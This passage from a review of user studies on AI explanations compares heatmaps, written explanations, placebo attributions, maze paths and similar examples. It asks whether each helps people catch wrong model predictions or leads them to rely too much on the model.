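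The gain of 4.5 points over the heatmap is more encouraging, but a clinician can't tell which X-rays it applies to unless she already knows whether the suggestion is right, and then she wouldn't need the explanation. The result is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that text would help if the system wrote correct explanations for right suggestions and visibly bad ones for wrong suggestions. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers sorted each kind of explanation separately, so the X-rays in this group were not exactly the same for heatmaps as for the combination. Their statistical model does, however, adjust for how difficult each X-ray was.

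When clinicians in the study correctly rejected a wrong suggestion, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were. This suggests that a heatmap highlighting the wrong part of the chest can reveal a mistake, much as two misclassified neighbours did for the participants who judged incomes. The study did not find this pattern for written explanations, perhaps because an incorrect sentence about an X-ray still reads like one from a radiology report.

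A combination may also help by showing a relation that the attribution leaves out. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) explain models that score how similar two items are. They combine a feature attribution with an analogy, which is another pair of items related in the same way. In one example, the input is two sentences about foreign logging and fishing companies, only one of which mentions a "dolphin scheme". The attribution shades the important words, while the analogy gives two sentences about trade with Singapore, only one of which adds that Singapore is a small city-state. The analogy suggests that the extra context accounts for the model's score. This is a good argument that the two forms contain different information, but it does not show that people make better decisions when they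 have both.

### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation might change people's decisions simply because it is there. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested for this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by giving some participants a placebo, a bar chart of randomly chosen feature scores. The 796 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chose between two models instead of judging single predictions.

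Both models predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, but one was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. In each of ten trials, participants saw an explanation of each model's prediction and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. The right choice was always the model trained on New York listings. Different groups saw random scores, SHAP scores, or the coefficients of a ridge or lasso linear model. Some groups saw 19 numerical features, and others saw a sparse version with eight more features, most of them categories encoded as separate columns.

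| Explanation | 19 features | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The 60.2 per cent for random scores is higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without better information chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although they had been told not to rely on it. That strategy would be right in five of the ten trials with 19 features and six of the ten with the sparse version, which almost exactly matches the results of people with random scores.

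On the sparse version, SHAP raised accuracy by 9 points over the placebo. Without the placebo, the gain would have seemed to be nearly 20 points, measured from chance. With 19 features, SHAP's gain over the placebo was only 3 points. The ridge coefficients did better than random scores on one version and 13.5 points worse on the other. Whether an attribution helps or harms can therefore depend on which features are used, even when the task and the kind of participant stay the same.

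The object heatmap in the study by Nguyen and colleagues is a similar control, because it contains no information about the classifier. People who saw it were about as accurate as people who saw Grad-CAM, on ImageNet and on dog images. Whatever Grad-CAM revealed about the network apparently did not help people judge its labels.

The study of X-rays had no placebo text, so some of the extra agreement with written explanations may have come simply from seeing a confident sentence. The study of incomes and biographies didn't include randomly chosen training examples. If random examples with the model's errors had made people equally suspicious, we would conclude that similarity to the case at hand didn't matter.

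### The effort of checking

People may accept a wrong prediction because checking it takes too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people will still either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

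One test used mazes and had 731 participants. Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI predicted which one was reachable. It was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was the path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes with or without a highlighted path. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), where people could easily find the exit, the path made no difference to overreliance. It made no clear difference in medium mazes (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), which are hard to solve without help, the path reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy.

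A second experiment compared the highlighted path with the same path written out in words ("left, up, right, up"). In medium and large mazes, people relied too much on the AI more often with the written path than with the highlighted one, and the written path did no better than no explanation. Since the two paths contained the same information, the difference must have come from the effort of matching the words to the maze. Overreliance fell to zero when the highlighted path turned blue where it went through a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

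In the maze, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, so a person can check the answer without knowing anything about the AI. Most predictions come with no such proof, and a feature attribution does not provide one. If a heatmap shows that the model relied on the lower left lung, a doctor knows where to look but still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

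Nearest training images don't prove that a label is right, but they can help people judge it when the classes are easy to tell apart. Comparing a bee-eater with three lorikeets takes a second or two, but most people don't know enough to compare two similar breeds of dog. This would explain why nearest training images helped people spot mistakes on ImageNet but led them to miss mistakes on adversarial photographs of dogs.

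Effort explains the results for text less well. Clinicians took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent longer on the text and still accepted more wrong suggestions, so they were presumably reading it without checking it. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection. Their participants had to think aloud and were probably more engaged than usual, yet they relied too much on the AI when they had feature attributions. Several deferred to the model because they couldn't find a reason to disagree with the scores or weren't sure enough of their own judgement. Making people pay attention will not help much if the explanation contains nothing they can check.

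### Images, text and tables

No kind of explanation is best in every setting. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences on machine learning and human–computer interaction. About half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or a placebo found that explanations increased trust. Results for objective understanding, such as the ability to predict a model's output, were also mixed.

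The results for decisions made with a model's help look better. In the survey's summary, nine papers report that at least one kind of explanation improved performance, and three report a kind that made no significant difference, with one paper in both groups. These counts don't measure the size of the benefit, and researchers may be more likely to publish positive results. Some of the gains may also have come from people agreeing more often with an accurate model. Rong and colleagues warn that when a study only compares explanations with each other, one will always do best, even if none of them helps.

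Results can also differ between kinds of data within a single study. According to the survey, LIME helped people predict the model's outputs on tables but not on text in Hase and Bansal's tests. In one of the surveyed studies of text classification, feature attributions improved people's decisions and similar examples did not, the opposite of the result with the biographies. In another study, explanations improved novices' performance but made experts perform worse.

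The kind of data seems to affect how people use examples. Anyone can compare photographs of familiar things quickly. Biographies take longer to read, but they can teach the reader something new. One participant noticed that a biography and a similar example both mentioned the same organisation, realised that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher". With census data, people could compare examples column by column but learned less from them. In some decisions, the model was right, the participant was wrong at first, and the model had misclassified one of the two examples. Participants then switched to the right answer in five of nine decisions about biographies and in none of six about incomes. These are very few decisions, but the results fit what participants said while they worked.

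A developer who finds that examples help people judge photographs can't assume that examples will also help with loan applications. It probably matters more whether users can see a relevant difference between the case and the example, which depends on their expertise as well as on the data.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

After the X-ray study, 78 per cent of the clinicians ranked the system with text first or second out of four, more than for any other system, although text had led to the most overreliance. Heatmaps had the worst average rank, below even no explanation. All the suggestions came from the same network, but the researchers had told participants that each condition used a different model. Participants estimated the model with heatmaps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text.

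Preferences were also a poor guide to accuracy among people who judged incomes and biographies. Eleven preferred feature attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred attributions, seven had been more accurate with examples. Some said that the highlighted words sped up their reading, which may be why they missed mistakes. Several participants suggested highlighting important words in the similar examples, much like the training-feature attribution that found planted words in film reviews.

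Clinicians rated explanations as more useful when their own decision had been right, so their ratings contained some information about what had helped. But they rated text highest whether or not it had helped, so a developer who chose the highest-rated form would be choosing the one most likely to make clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis.

Automatic scores are an unreliable substitute for testing explanations with people. Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it matches a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that three such scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how accurately people judged the images. A heatmap that covers the right object looks sensible, but it often covers the same object when the model's label is wrong.

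### People and the models of their day

The newest of these experiments is from 2024. Participants worked with an image network from 2015, random forests, a simulated maze solver and a small radiology model, none of which could answer questions about its own explanations. There appear to be few experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which people use a current language model with an attribution, either alone or alongside another explanation. The tests with language-model judges do not substitute for such experiments.

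There is even less evidence about influential examples. Chen and colleagues considered influence functions but chose nearest neighbours because they are simpler. The studies of planted faults used influential examples for a different purpose, so it is still an open question whether they help people decide to accept or reject a single prediction.

Some of the older findings probably still hold, since they concern people more than models. There is no obvious reason why a clinician who trusted a fluent explanation in 2024 would be more sceptical of a better-written one now. But the percentages may not apply to newer models, because the benefit of an explanation depends on how often the model is wrong. A clinician who reads 80 X-rays would see 24 wrong suggestions from a model with 70 per cent accuracy and four from a model with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers testing the more accurate model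 would therefore need six times as many X-rays to give her the same number of chances to catch a mistake.
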